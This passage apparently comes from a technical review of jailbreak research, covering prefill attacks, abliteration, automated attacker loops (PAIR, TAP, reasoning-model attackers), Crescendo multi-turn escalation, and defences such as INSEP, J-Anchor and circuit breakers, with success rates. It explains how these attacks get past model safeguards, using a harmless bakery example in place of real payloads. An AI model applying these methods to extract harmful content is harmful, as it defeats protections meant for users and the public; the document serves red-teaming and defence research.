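| GPT-OSS-120B, prefill in the reasoning | 1% | 1% | 17% | 25% |
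| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 15% | 30% | 91% | 100% |

DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 83% of the requests without any attack, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points to its any-strategy rate. Prefilling accounts for nearly all of Kimi-K2-Thinking's 100% rate.

The figure of 50 models also needs some care because 13 of them are base models, which have had no training as chat assistants. Without a prefill, these gave harmful answers to between 70% and 98% of requests, given 115 tries. Among the other 37, the any-strategy rate ran from 70% to 100% and exceeded 90% for 31 models, if GPT-OSS is counted with its reasoning skipped.

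Larger models were generally no harder to jailbreak with a prefill. For the Llama 3.1 chat models without a prefill, the rate for the best group of five fell from 67% at 8 billion parameters to 36% at 70 billion and 23% at 405 billion. With the best prefill strategy, the rates were 93%, 93% and 91%. The larger models refused plain requests much more often, but this gave them almost no protection once the attacker had written the opening. In one family of Qwen reasoning models, the any-strategy rate rose with size, from 70% to 84%.

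The choice of prefill made a large difference. Across six recent models, a generic phrase of agreement succeeded on an average of 20% of requests, while agreement that named the subject of the request succeeded on 47%. The three best types, which went beyond agreement by, for instance, imitating a source of authority or starting the content itself, averaged between 67% and 74%. Prefills that scrambled the text did badly. A tester who tries only a generic agreement could conclude that a model is far more robust than it is. The advantage of naming the subject fits Kwon's finding that the model follows what the opening commits it to.

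### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before their final answer, so an attacker can prefill either one. Struppek and colleagues mainly placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning. In most of these models, successful attacks produced harmful instructions in the reasoning, and the model often then refused in its final answer. The researchers counted these attacks as successes because the instructions were usually detailed and well organised. That is reasonable for an open-weight model, whose user can read everything it writes. A product that shows only the final answer would reveal less, so a tester should record which part of the output contained the harmful material.

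GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, resisted prefills in its reasoning fairly well, with an any-strategy rate of 25%. When the researchers skipped the reasoning and prefilled the final answer, the rate reached 100%. Skipping the reasoning also raised the baseline rate, without a prefill, from 1% to 30%. Much of this model's resistance therefore seems to depend on its reasoning, which anyone who runs the model can skip.

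The best-strategy rate of 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the other model that appears resistant, is a cautious lower estimate because it depends heavily on the rule that both judges must agree. The rate is 88% with one judge alone and 97% with the other, although both judges flagged few of the model's answers to unprefilled requests. They evidently disagreed about many answers, perhaps because harmful reasoning followed by a refusal is hard to classify. A tester should not treat the 32% as evidence that the model blocks two-thirds of attacks.

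The evidence for GPT-OSS-120B is firmer. When the prefill is in the model's reasoning, one judge gives a best-strategy rate of 20%, close to the 17% from both judges together. The second judge gives 64%, but it also gives 46% without a prefill, so it was probably mislabeling many of this model's safe answers.

The researchers then raised the success rate by tailoring prefills to these two models. It reached 92% on GPT-OSS-120B, with its reasoning left in place, and 55% on Qwen3-Next Thinking. They did this without much prompt engineering, so a determined attacker could probably achieve higher success rates than the general-purpose prefills did.

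### How useful the answers are

A prefilled model can still lose some of its ability. Struppek and colleagues tested this by adding prefills to harmless mathematics problems. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of them. Nearly all types of prefill that skipped its reasoning lowered this by 10 to 54 percentage points. The tailored prefill, which kept the reasoning, lowered it by only 4.8 points. The two Qwen3-Next models' scores fell little or not at all under most types of prefill.

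The researchers point out that answers to harmful requests that need only recalled facts may suffer less than answers to mathematics problems. Most of their harmful requests required little reasoning. They did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, so the high success rates show only that models produced detailed text that appeared useful.

On open-weight models, an alternative to prefilling is abliteration, in which an attacker finds the direction in the model's activations that best separates harmful from harmless prompts, then edits the parameters to remove it. The resulting model rarely refuses requests. Struppek and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare answers from abliterated models with successful prefilled answers to the same requests, judging clarity, completeness and depth. GPT-5.2 rated the prefilled answer better in 87% of comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B, but rated the abliterated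 model's answer better in 86% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. For some models, testing only with prefilling will therefore underestimate the quality of harmful output that someone with the weights could obtain.

### Who can use it

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its answers with very little code and no further training. Users of a hosted model can prefill only if the provider allows it, and Struppek and colleagues note that several providers' APIs do.

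Prefilling requires the model to continue an unfinished answer. An API may let a developer add complete assistant messages to the conversation history, but the model then begins a new answer. The added messages may influence that answer, but the model can still refuse from its first token. To check whether a model accepts prefills, a tester can end the input halfway through a harmless sentence about the bakery's opening hours. A model that accepts them should continue from the middle of that sentence.

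Anthropic's API supported prefilling in 2025 but rejects it from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards. API users therefore cannot use the attack on those models, regardless of how the models would respond to a prefill. Prefilling success rates measured through the API on older Claude models do not apply to API users of the newer ones.

### Training a model to recover

Providers can refuse prefills in an API, but a developer who releases a model's weights has to build any protection into the model. The most direct approach is to train it on answers that start with harmful content and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues proposed this as a remedy for shallow training. In the toy case, the training aims to raise the model's 5% chance of switching to a refusal.

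*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of training in a defence designed mainly against abliteration. It gives the model a harmful request followed by a randomly chosen agreeing opening, and teaches it to continue with a refusal. To counter abliteration, it makes harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the direction that abliteration removes, so removing that direction does little to weaken the model's ability to refuse. Other training terms preserve the model's existing refusals and its normal answers to harmless requests.

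Across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, INSEP reduced the average harm score under prefilling from 0.339 to 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. The percentages above are attack success rates, so they cannot be compared with these scores. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.101 without any defence, 0.062 with INSEP but without its prefill training, and 0.022 with the full method. About half of the improvement on that model therefore came from parts of INSEP other than the prefill training.

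A low harm score is not enough if the model also refuses harmless requests. In the same comparison, a method called LAT, which trains a model while disturbing its activations, had an even lower average harm score under prefilling, at 0.003, but one of the eight models trained with it refused 86% of harmless requests. Another defence, ART, also trains on harmful openings, yet its average was 0.286, only slightly better than no defence. Training on harmful openings evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will recover from them.

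A developer also has to consider repeated attempts. Suppose training raises the bakery chatbot's chance of turning back from 5% to 90%, so that a single prefill succeeds 10% of the time instead of 95%. If each opening's chance of success were independent, an attacker who tried 22 different openings would still get the recipe about 90% of the time. Attempts on a real model are not independent, but a defence tested with one or two openings may look much stronger than it would against the 115 that Struppek and colleagues used. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model to undo the protection, a threat that Brugere and colleagues did not test.

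### Restoring refusal while the model writes

A company that hosts a model can intervene during generation instead. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) measured signals of harmfulness and refusal in the activations at each token of a prefill. Both signals faded as the prefill continued, but refusal faded faster. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had fallen to the level found in harmless conversations, while the harm signal was still detectable. This is compatible with Kwon's finding, because Kwon's probe read the activations at the end of the prompt, which a prefill cannot change.

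J-Anchor, their defence, records both signals just before the answer begins. If they are too weak to suggest a harmful request, it does nothing. Otherwise it sets a target for refusal and adds back whatever is missing as the model reads the prefill and continues the answer. In simplified form:

target = ρ × max(refusal before the answer, harm before the answer)

correction = max(0, target − current refusal)

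The researchers express the signals in standard deviations from the average for harmless text, and set ρ to 2 or 3 depending on the model. With ρ at 3, if refusal starts at 2 and harm at 1, the target is 6. If refusal then drops to 0.5, the correction is 5.5. The target here is three times the original level, although the researchers describe the correction as restoring refusal. Raising ρ too far makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

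On three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, a short prefill succeeded on 54% to 89% of requests without a defence and on at most 3.8% with J-Anchor. A 500-token prefill succeeded on 83% to 94% without J-Anchor and on at most 2.5% with it. J-Anchor was less effective on a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, where the 500-token prefill still succeeded on 11.5% of StrongREJECT requests. These tests always used the most probable token, so repeating a prefill would have added little. The figures are therefore not comparable with the any-strategy rates from 115 tries.

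On two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, J-Anchor raised the refusal rate by only 0 to 5.3 percentage points. An earlier defence, ADA-LP, blocked prefills slightly better on Llama-3.1-8B and refused these harmless requests at a similar rate. On the other two models, it refused between 41% and 68% of them, far more than J-Anchor did.

Yang and colleagues also pushed the activations in random directions to check whether the refusal signal was responsible for the effect. With short prefills and StrongREJECT requests, attacks still succeeded 35% to 50% of the time on three of the four models, so the direction mattered there. On Gemma 4, the random changes worked almost as well as J-Anchor, which suggests that disrupting the continuation may be enough for that model. The researchers turned off reasoning in both Qwen models, so these results do not show how J-Anchor would handle a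 prefill placed in the reasoning. Because J-Anchor works alongside the model without changing its parameters, anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it.

A hosted service can also check the request before the model answers. Kwon points out that a prefill cannot interfere with a safeguard classifier that reads only the user's prompt. But the classifier still has to recognise the request as harmful. Kwon's probe gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful prompts worded like its training examples, but only 0.49 to harmful prompts from another collection.

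## PAIR: one model rewriting prompts against another

PAIR automates the rewording of a question, and the prompts it produces are ordinary readable text. A provider can't stop users from rewording a question the way it can stop callers from prefilling an answer.

### How the loop works

Chao and colleagues begin by giving the attacker model a system prompt that states the objective, meaning the content they want from the target. The system prompt also sets the format of the attacker's replies and includes examples of attack prompts, with reasons why they might work. Each round then has four steps:

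1. The attacker model writes a prompt.
2. The target model answers it.
3. The judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the software adds the prompt, answer and score to the attacker model's conversation, and the next round begins.

The loop stops at the first success or after a set number of rounds. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation, so an earlier refusal can't make it more likely to refuse the next version.

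The attacker model writes an assessment with each prompt, covering how the last attempt went and what to change. Only the prompt goes to the target. Language models often do better at a task when they write out their reasoning first, and the assessments let a tester follow the search. Chao and colleagues wrote three versions of the attacker's system prompt, each built around one persuasion style: role-playing, logical appeal or authority endorsement.

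Suppose the attacker model is trying to get the recipe for the bakery's anniversary cake. In the first round, it places the request in a fictional scene but names the cake. The chatbot refuses, the judge records a failure, and the attacker attributes the refusal to the name. In the second round, the attacker keeps the fictional scene but describes the cake instead of naming it. The chatbot lists the ingredients without quantities, which a strict judge still counts as a failure. A third prompt could ask for the quantities, but it would have to identify the cake again because the chatbot has no record of the list it just gave.

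### Breadth and depth

PAIR runs several of these searches, called streams, in parallel. With N streams of up to K rounds each, it sends at most N × K queries per request, so the original settings of N = 30 and K = 3 allow up to 90. Three streams of 30 rounds would have the same limit but would refine a few ideas instead of trying many.

Running more streams helps because a stream that starts badly doesn't hold back the others. If each stream had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 30 would succeed is 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%. Making more attempts within a stream helps only if the attacker model can use earlier failures to write better prompts.

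Chao and colleagues ran streams of up to 12 rounds against Vicuna and found that jailbreaks were most likely in the first or second. With more than 50 rounds, the success rate fell because the attacker model kept repeating itself. A first-round success involves no feedback, so much of PAIR's success on Vicuna came from having a model write many different disguises for the request, and less from refining them.

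### The original results

The table gives the results on 100 JailbreakBench requests, with Llama Guard as the judge and Mixtral, an open-weight model, as the attacker. The last column gives the average success rate of ten popular jailbreak templates that people wrote and shared online.

| Target model | PAIR success rate | Queries per success | Human-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | 56% |
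| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | 0% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none | 0% |

These models are now outdated, but their results still show how much a attack's success can depend on the target. With the same budget, PAIR succeeded on nearly every request to one model and on none to another. Chao and colleagues attribute the low rates on Llama 2 and Claude to more extensive safety training.

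The "twenty queries" in the paper's title refers only to successful searches. On GPT-4, the 48 successes took an average of 23.7 queries each, but the 52 failures presumably used all 90. Dividing the total number of queries by the number of successes gives about 121 queries per jailbreak. On Vicuna, where few searches failed, the same calculation gives about 22.

Even so, PAIR needed far fewer resources than GCG, the leading automated attack at the time. GCG optimises the string it adds to a prompt using gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the model's output, so it requires access to the target's parameters. It also used about 256,000 queries per request and took 1.8 hours on a specialised processor, whereas PAIR took 34 seconds and cost about three cents on Vicuna.

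It is less clear whether PAIR also succeeds more often than GCG. Chao and colleagues report GCG success rates of 56% on Vicuna and 2% on Llama 2, both below PAIR's. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) cites the same paper for GCG rates of 98% and 54%, apparently from an earlier version that used AdvBench requests. By those figures, GCG was much stronger than PAIR on Llama 2.

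### Prompts that work on other models

A prompt that jailbreaks one model often works on another, which researchers call transfer. Of the PAIR prompts that succeeded on GPT-4, 71% also succeeded on Vicuna, 65% on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini Pro, but only 2% on Llama 2 and none on Claude 2.1. Prompts found on Vicuna worked on GPT-4 27% of the time, compared with 4% for GCG's strings. Chao and colleagues think PAIR's prompts transfer better because they are meaningful text and so exploit weaknesses shared by models with similar training data.

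### Which parts of PAIR matter

Chao and colleagues also changed one part of PAIR at a time, with Vicuna as the target. The success rate fell from 93% to 76% when they removed the example prompts from the attacker's instructions, and from 93% to 87% when they removed the self-assessment instead.

The 93% is puzzling because the main results give 88% for what seems to be the same configuration. If the two figures come from separate runs, chance alone can move the rate by five points, so the six-point drop from removing the self-assessment is weak evidence that it helps. The 17-point drop from removing the examples is less likely to be due to chance.

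The success rate also depended on the attacker model. Mixtral reached 88%, the much smaller Vicuna 78% and GPT-3.5 69%. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's own safety training hindered it, and that open-weight models are easier to keep to the required format. Role-playing was the most effective persuasion style. Used alone, it jailbroke Vicuna on 82 requests, compared with 88 for all three styles together. Authority endorsement was usually the least effective.

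### TAP: branching and pruning

Mehrotra and colleagues extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker model writes several variations of each remaining prompt. An evaluator model discards the variations that are no longer requests for the original content, and the target answers the rest. The evaluator then scores those answers from 1 to 10. The search ends if an answer scores 10. Otherwise, the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. PAIR is the special case of TAP with one variation per prompt and no discarding.

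In the bakery example, one variation might ask for a good celebration cake instead of the anniversary cake. The chatbot would answer, but the answer would be useless to the attacker, so TAP removes this prompt without sending it to the chatbot.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. Their PAIR rates differ from the original ones because the requests, attacker, judge and some model versions differ.

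| Target model | PAIR success rate | PAIR average queries | TAP success rate | TAP average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

TAP succeeded more often than PAIR on the GPT models, with fewer queries. The comparison on Claude 3 Opus is less fair, because some of TAP's advantage may come from a higher query limit. PAIR's limit was probably 60, since it averaged exactly 60 queries on Llama 2, where every search failed. TAP's settings allow more than 300, and it averaged 116 on Claude.

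Mehrotra and colleagues then removed each addition in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, TAP's success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they ran the weaker version 40 times per request and counted the request as a success if any attempt worked. Without the off-topic filter, the rate was 72% and the average number of queries more than doubled, to 55.4. The filter's effect on success is less certain than its effect on queries, since the 12-point drop is only six of the 50 requests.

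### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR and TAP rely on software that manages the search. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, *Nature Communications*, 2026) tested whether a reasoning model could plan and run an attack by itself. Four reasoning models received a system prompt with a harmful objective, advice on persuasion and instructions for handling refusals. Each then attacked nine target models, holding one ten-turn conversation per target for each of 70 objectives.

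Unlike in PAIR, the target here keeps the whole conversation, so the attacker can build on earlier answers, as in Crescendo. Three judge models scored every answer from 0 to 5. Only a 5, given for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a jailbreak.

The study's headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 objectives. An objective counts as a success if any target's answer to any attacker scored 5, the maximum, on any turn. Four attackers, nine targets and ten turns allow 360 answers per objective, so the rate is a very poor measure of how well a particular model resists. Against all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer for 2.86% of objectives, o4-mini for 34.29%, GPT-4o for 61.43% and DeepSeek-V3 for 90%.

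The attackers' success rates also varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of objectives against at least one target, Grok 3 Mini on 87.14%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71.43% and Qwen3 235B on 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the target, or mixed up its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the objectives directly to the target models, no model gave top-scoring answers to more than 4.28% of the objectives. They made only one try for this baseline, compared with 40 per target for the attacks, although the temperature of 0 limits how much repeating the requests could have raised the rate.

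They also used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as an attacker on ten objectives, and only 4 of 900 answers scored a 5. They conclude that reasoning is essential for a high success rate, but one non-reasoning attacker is weak evidence for that. DeepSeek-V3's conversations also had a higher average harm score (0.885) than those of Qwen3 235B (0.55), which is a reasoning model. Reasoning was evidently not enough when the attacker didn't stick to the task.

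The attack took more human preparation than "autonomous" suggests. The researchers refined the system prompt through extensive testing, and a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear to work. They could not check the accuracy of most of the harmful answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash served as attacker, target and judge, which could bias its scores, though the judges' average scores agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample of 100 answers.

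### PAIR on models from 2025 and 2026

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran PAIR against two recent Anthropic models through their API. He used eight streams of up to 12 rounds (at most 96 queries) and an open-weight attacker model without refusal training. After the search, five other models reviewed every apparent success, which counted only if at least four judged the answer harmful.

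PAIR succeeded on 7.66% of 4,346 requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.70% of 3,766 requests to Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 run covered only about half of the harm subcategories, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Some areas were also weaker than these averages suggest. For example, PAIR succeeded on 18.5% of cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

Franco ran TAP on a larger set of 7,826 requests. It succeeded on 8.52% for Opus 4.8, 5.02% for Fable 5 and 8.75% for the newer Fable 5.1. Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of TAP's attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that drew a reply, TAP's success rates on the two models were nearly the same, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Fable 5's lower overall rate therefore came mostly from not replying, which still protects users but is different from giving a safe answer.

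Franco also tested a method that rewrites each request once, using a persuasion strategy and no feedback. Its success rate was 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5, but 7.63% on Fable 5.1, close to TAP's rate. He used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, so the increase may not be entirely due to the target. When PAIR and TAP succeeded, they usually needed only one or two refinement steps, much as Chao and colleagues had found on Vicuna.

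PAIR is also used in larger test suites. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a suite that has been run on more than 120 models, with the providers' content filters left on. The suite's overall jailbreak score averages PAIR with two other tests, one of which hides the request in a cipher. A model can do well on that average because it resists fixed tricks, so the PAIR score itself is a better measure of resistance to adaptive attackers.

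### When the search fails

A low PAIR success rate may mean that the target is robust, or that the attacker model failed to produce usable attacks. In a small multi-turn test, *ADVERSA* (2026) reports that the attacker model refused to write its attack on three turns against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The target received no attack on those turns, but they would still count towards its apparent resistance. DeepSeek-R1, the most successful attacker in the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, often withdrew on ethical grounds once it recognised that a jailbreak had worked. Testers should count how many of the attacker's turns gave the target a usable attack prompt, and rerun the test with another attacker if many didn't.

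The prompts can also drift away from the original request. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, ran PAIR on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. PAIR cut the share of answers with refusal phrases from 52% to 13%, so a keyword judge would count 87% of requests as a success. But it also raised the share of answers that a Llama Guard model judged safe from 53% to 68%. The most likely explanation is that PAIR had softened many requests until a harmless answer satisfied them, although Kim and colleagues do not test this.

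Drift of this kind shows up when refusals fall but harmful answers don't rise, provided the judge compares each answer with the original request.

The most serious distortion comes from the judge inside the loop. PAIR keeps searching until that judge scores a response as a jailbreak, so it finds responses the judge scores wrongly as well as real failures by the target. In Franco's test, only 15.5% of the apparent PAIR successes on Opus 4.8 survived review by five judges. That implies the loop's judge flagged about 2,150 requests, which would have given a success rate of about 49% instead of 7.66%.

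The confirmed rate may be too low. Franco's searches stopped early when the scorer recorded a success, so a false positive ended the search before it could find a real jailbreak. Reviewing the answers afterwards removes the false positives but doesn't show whether further attempts would have succeeded. A tester can avoid this by using a stricter judge inside the loop, or by letting the search continue after each apparent success.

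A judge can also be too strict. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which tests a jailbreak defence, describes PAIR runs in which no answer scored the 10 that PAIR's official code requires. The researchers instead counted scores of 9 and above as successes. Under the official rule, PAIR's success rate would have been zero, whatever the answers contained.

Judge errors affect some targets more than others. In the original PAIR experiments, Claude 2.1 received up to 90 prompts for each of 100 requests, and Llama Guard flagged none of the roughly 9,000 answers. A judge is unlikely to misclassify plain refusals. PAIR results most need a second check when the target model gives partial or evasive answers.

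### Defences, and what the provider can see

Filters for strange text do little against PAIR. Chao and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, which blocks prompts that a language model finds improbable. On Vicuna, it cut GCG's success rate from 56% to 3% but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. SmoothLLM, which runs several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results, lowered PAIR's rate from 88% to 39% on Vicuna and from 48% to 25% on GPT-4. Both tests used prompts that PAIR had developed against an undefended model, so an attacker model that received feedback from the defended one might have done better.

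Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP and PAIR against GPT-4 with Llama Guard checking its answers and replacing unsafe ones with a refusal. The filter lowered TAP's success rate from 90% to 84% and PAIR's from 60% to 39%. Because the searches ran against the filtered system, they could look for prompts that got past the filter as well as the model.

Other defences remind the target of its safety rules. Kim and colleagues inserted a safety reminder into a model's reasoning at points where the model was very confident about what comes next. Against PAIR attacks, this raised the share of safe answers from 68% to 91% on the small DeepSeek-R1 model. It also raised refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests from 4.4% to 19.2%. Hagendorff and colleagues added a fixed instruction to every message the target received, telling it to refuse if the conversation had escalated towards harm. With DeepSeek-R1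 as the attacker, only 5 of 900 attack prompts then produced a top-scoring answer. They did not measure how many legitimate requests the instruction would block.

The target model receives each PAIR prompt in isolation, but the provider can also check its logs for an account that sends dozens of messages with the same aim and a changing pretext, most of them refused. Grouping messages by meaning rather than exact wording could reveal this pattern even if no single message looks dangerous. Ordinary users also rephrase a question after a mistaken refusal, but they rarely do so 90 times.

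This signal is weakest when the attack works quickly, since ten queries on one subject are not unusual. It disappears if the attacker develops the prompt on another model, because the provider then receives only the finished prompt. If a provider suspends a tester's account partway through a run, the remaining requests will look like refusals unless the logs separate blocked calls from the model's own answers.

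## Crescendo: escalating over a conversation

Crescendo builds each request on the target model's earlier answers in a single conversation, whereas PAIR starts a new conversation for every attempt. Russinovich and colleagues, who developed Crescendo at Microsoft, compare it to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

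### How the conversation escalates

The attacker opens with a question the model would answer for anyone. The requests then escalate, often referring to the model's last answer only as "it" or "that". The attacker rarely has to name the forbidden content because it already appears in the model's answers.

In the bakery example, suppose the chatbot's answer about the history of celebration cakes mentions the anniversary cake in passing. The tester asks how that one differs from the others, then what goes between its layers, and finally asks the chatbot to turn its notes into a kitchen card. A filter that checks only the last message would miss the escalation, because that message is just a harmless request to reformat some notes.

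If the chatbot refuses to discuss the layers, the tester backtracks, which removes the refusal from the conversation history, and tries a smaller step. Russinovich and colleagues tested the effect of backtracking on GPT-4 with 15 tasks, allowing 0, 5 or 10 backtracks. Some tasks succeeded every time without backtracking, but others rarely did. Doubling the number of rounds only partly made up for the lack of backtracking.

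The Crescendo paper also reports running the attack by hand on seven chat systems, with up to four attempts at each of ten tasks. The attack worked on 69 of the 70 combinations of system and task, counting the two in which Gemini's output filter then blocked the answer.

### Crescendomation, the automated version

Crescendomation gives the attacker's job to a language model, GPT-4 in the original tests. Each round has four steps:

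1. The attacker model reads its instructions, which include examples of successful Crescendo conversations. It also gets a log of its earlier questions, with summaries and scores of the answers, and writes the next message.
2. The target model answers, with the conversation so far as context.
3. A refusal judge checks whether the target refused or a content filter stepped in. If so, the software deletes the message from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's log, marked as refused, and the next round begins. It can do this up to ten times.
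4. Otherwise, a judge decides whether the answer completes the task and gives a percentage and a reason. A second judge checks that reasoning, and the result goes into the attacker's log.

The second judge corrects cases where GPT-4 sometimes marked an answer as a failure because it broke safety rules, even though GPT-4's own evaluation said the answer completed the task.

Each run lasts up to ten rounds, and the researchers made ten separate runs per task. In the published algorithm, a refused message counts as a round, so the target gives at most ten answers per run and 100 per task.

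### The original comparison

Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendomation with four other attacks on 50 AdvBench requests. Many-shot jailbreaking fills one long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The Contextual Interaction Attack writes all its questions before contacting the target, and Chain of Attack refines its messages over several turns. In the table, "per run" is the average success rate of a single run, and "any run" is the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

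| Attack | GPT-4, per run | GPT-4, any run | Gemini Pro, per run | Gemini Pro, any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

According to the paper's abstract, Crescendo performs 29–61% better on GPT-4. These percentages are shares of Crescendo's own rate, and the gaps themselves are 16 to 34 percentage points. Chain of Attack's two figures are identical because the researchers used its default set-up instead of making ten separate runs.

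Replaying a successful conversation on a different model worked for some tasks but not others. For one misinformation task, the replayed questions succeeded at least 90% of the time on both GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, even though some of them referred to answers that model had never given. For two harder tasks, the replays almost never worked. A tester who replays a fixed set of conversations will therefore underestimate an attacker who adapts to the model's answers.

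### Circuit breakers against multi-turn attacks

One of the strongest defences against single-turn attacks in 2024 was a training method called circuit breakers. It changes the activations a model computes while writing harmful text, instead of teaching the model to recognise harmful requests. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) trains the model on two sets of text. The first contains harmful answers, usually without the requests that led to them, and the second contains ordinary conversations and refusals.

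For the harmful answers, training minimises this quantity:

loss = max(0, cosine similarity between the original model's activations and the new model's)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A similarity of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.8, and training pushes the loss towards zero. At that point the activations that supported the harmful answer are no longer available, and the model often produces gibberish. A second loss keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

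On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers cut the average success rate across ten test conditions, nearly all of them attacks, from 38.1% to 3.8%. Prefilling's success rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, and PAIR's from 18.7% to 7.5%. The model's score on a standard test of conversational ability barely changed.

Human attackers did far better. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red teamers through Scale AI to attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. The red teamers attempted 240 HarmBench requests in an ordinary chat without prefilling. Up to three people tried each request, for at most 30 minutes each and with no limit on messages. An attack counted as a success only if the attacker, a second person and a GPT-4o judge all agreed that it had worked.

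| Defence | Human attackers | Any of six automated attacks | PAIR alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 29.6% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% (developers' tests) | 0% (developers' tests) |

DERTA trains the model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer, and Cygnet combines circuit breakers with related methods. Li and colleagues did not run the automated attacks on Cygnet themselves, so Cygnet's figures are not directly comparable.

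The study shows that low success rates for automated single-turn attacks can be very misleading, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation. The human attacks differed from the automated ones in skill and time as well as in the use of several turns. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, but the study had no group of humans limited to a single message, a comparison Li and colleagues suggest for future work.

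The Cygnet result also depended on how the developer deployed the model. On the developer's chat website, the conversation ended when a circuit breaker tripped, while the API let the user continue. Li and colleagues counted only successes that came before the circuit breaker tripped. Including later ones would have raised the success rate from 70.4% to 77.5%.

Automated Crescendo attacks can get past circuit breakers. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that such attacks, run for ten harmful objectives, succeeded 64.2% of the time on ordinary Llama-3-8B and 54.2% of the time on the version with circuit breakers. The defence therefore removed only about 16% of successes, compared with about 90% in the single-turn tests by Zou and colleagues.

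The 54.2% average is a rough estimate. Rates for individual objectives ranged from 7.1% to 94.4%, so a different choice of objectives could have changed the average a lot. The researchers planned 20 attacks per objective, but no number of successes out of 20 gives 7.1%, so some runs probably failed to finish. They also found that the automated scorer's results didn't always match their definition of a jailbreak.

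### Why gradual requests work

Russinovich and colleagues tested how much each message contributes, using a three-message conversation that got Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated how likely the model was to comply from the probabilities of the answer's first word, because that word usually showed whether the model was agreeing or refusing.

With both earlier messages in place, the model complied with the last one 99.9% of the time. Without the first message, the rate fell to 17.3%. When both earlier messages were kept but the last one named the swear word instead of referring back to it, the rate fell below 1%.

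The researchers then added the model's previous answer to the conversation one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance generally rose with each sentence, but a sentence describing the word as controversial interrupted the rise. The probability still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence, so the build-up of related text seems to matter more than any particular sentence. These results come from one mild example on one old model.

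Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for the same effect in the model's activations. They took five successful Crescendo conversations, kept the final harmful answer fixed, and varied how much of the preceding conversation they gave the model. A classifier trained on activations from single-turn exchanges labelled each token of the answer as harmful or harmless. The more of the conversation the model was given, the fewer tokens the classifier labelled as harmful. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request, the share labelled harmful rose sharply.

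This could explain why circuit breakers fail. They train the model to disrupt activations typical of harmful single-turn exchanges, but the same words produce different activations at the end of a long, innocent-looking conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may be detecting some other difference between single-turn and multi-turn text.

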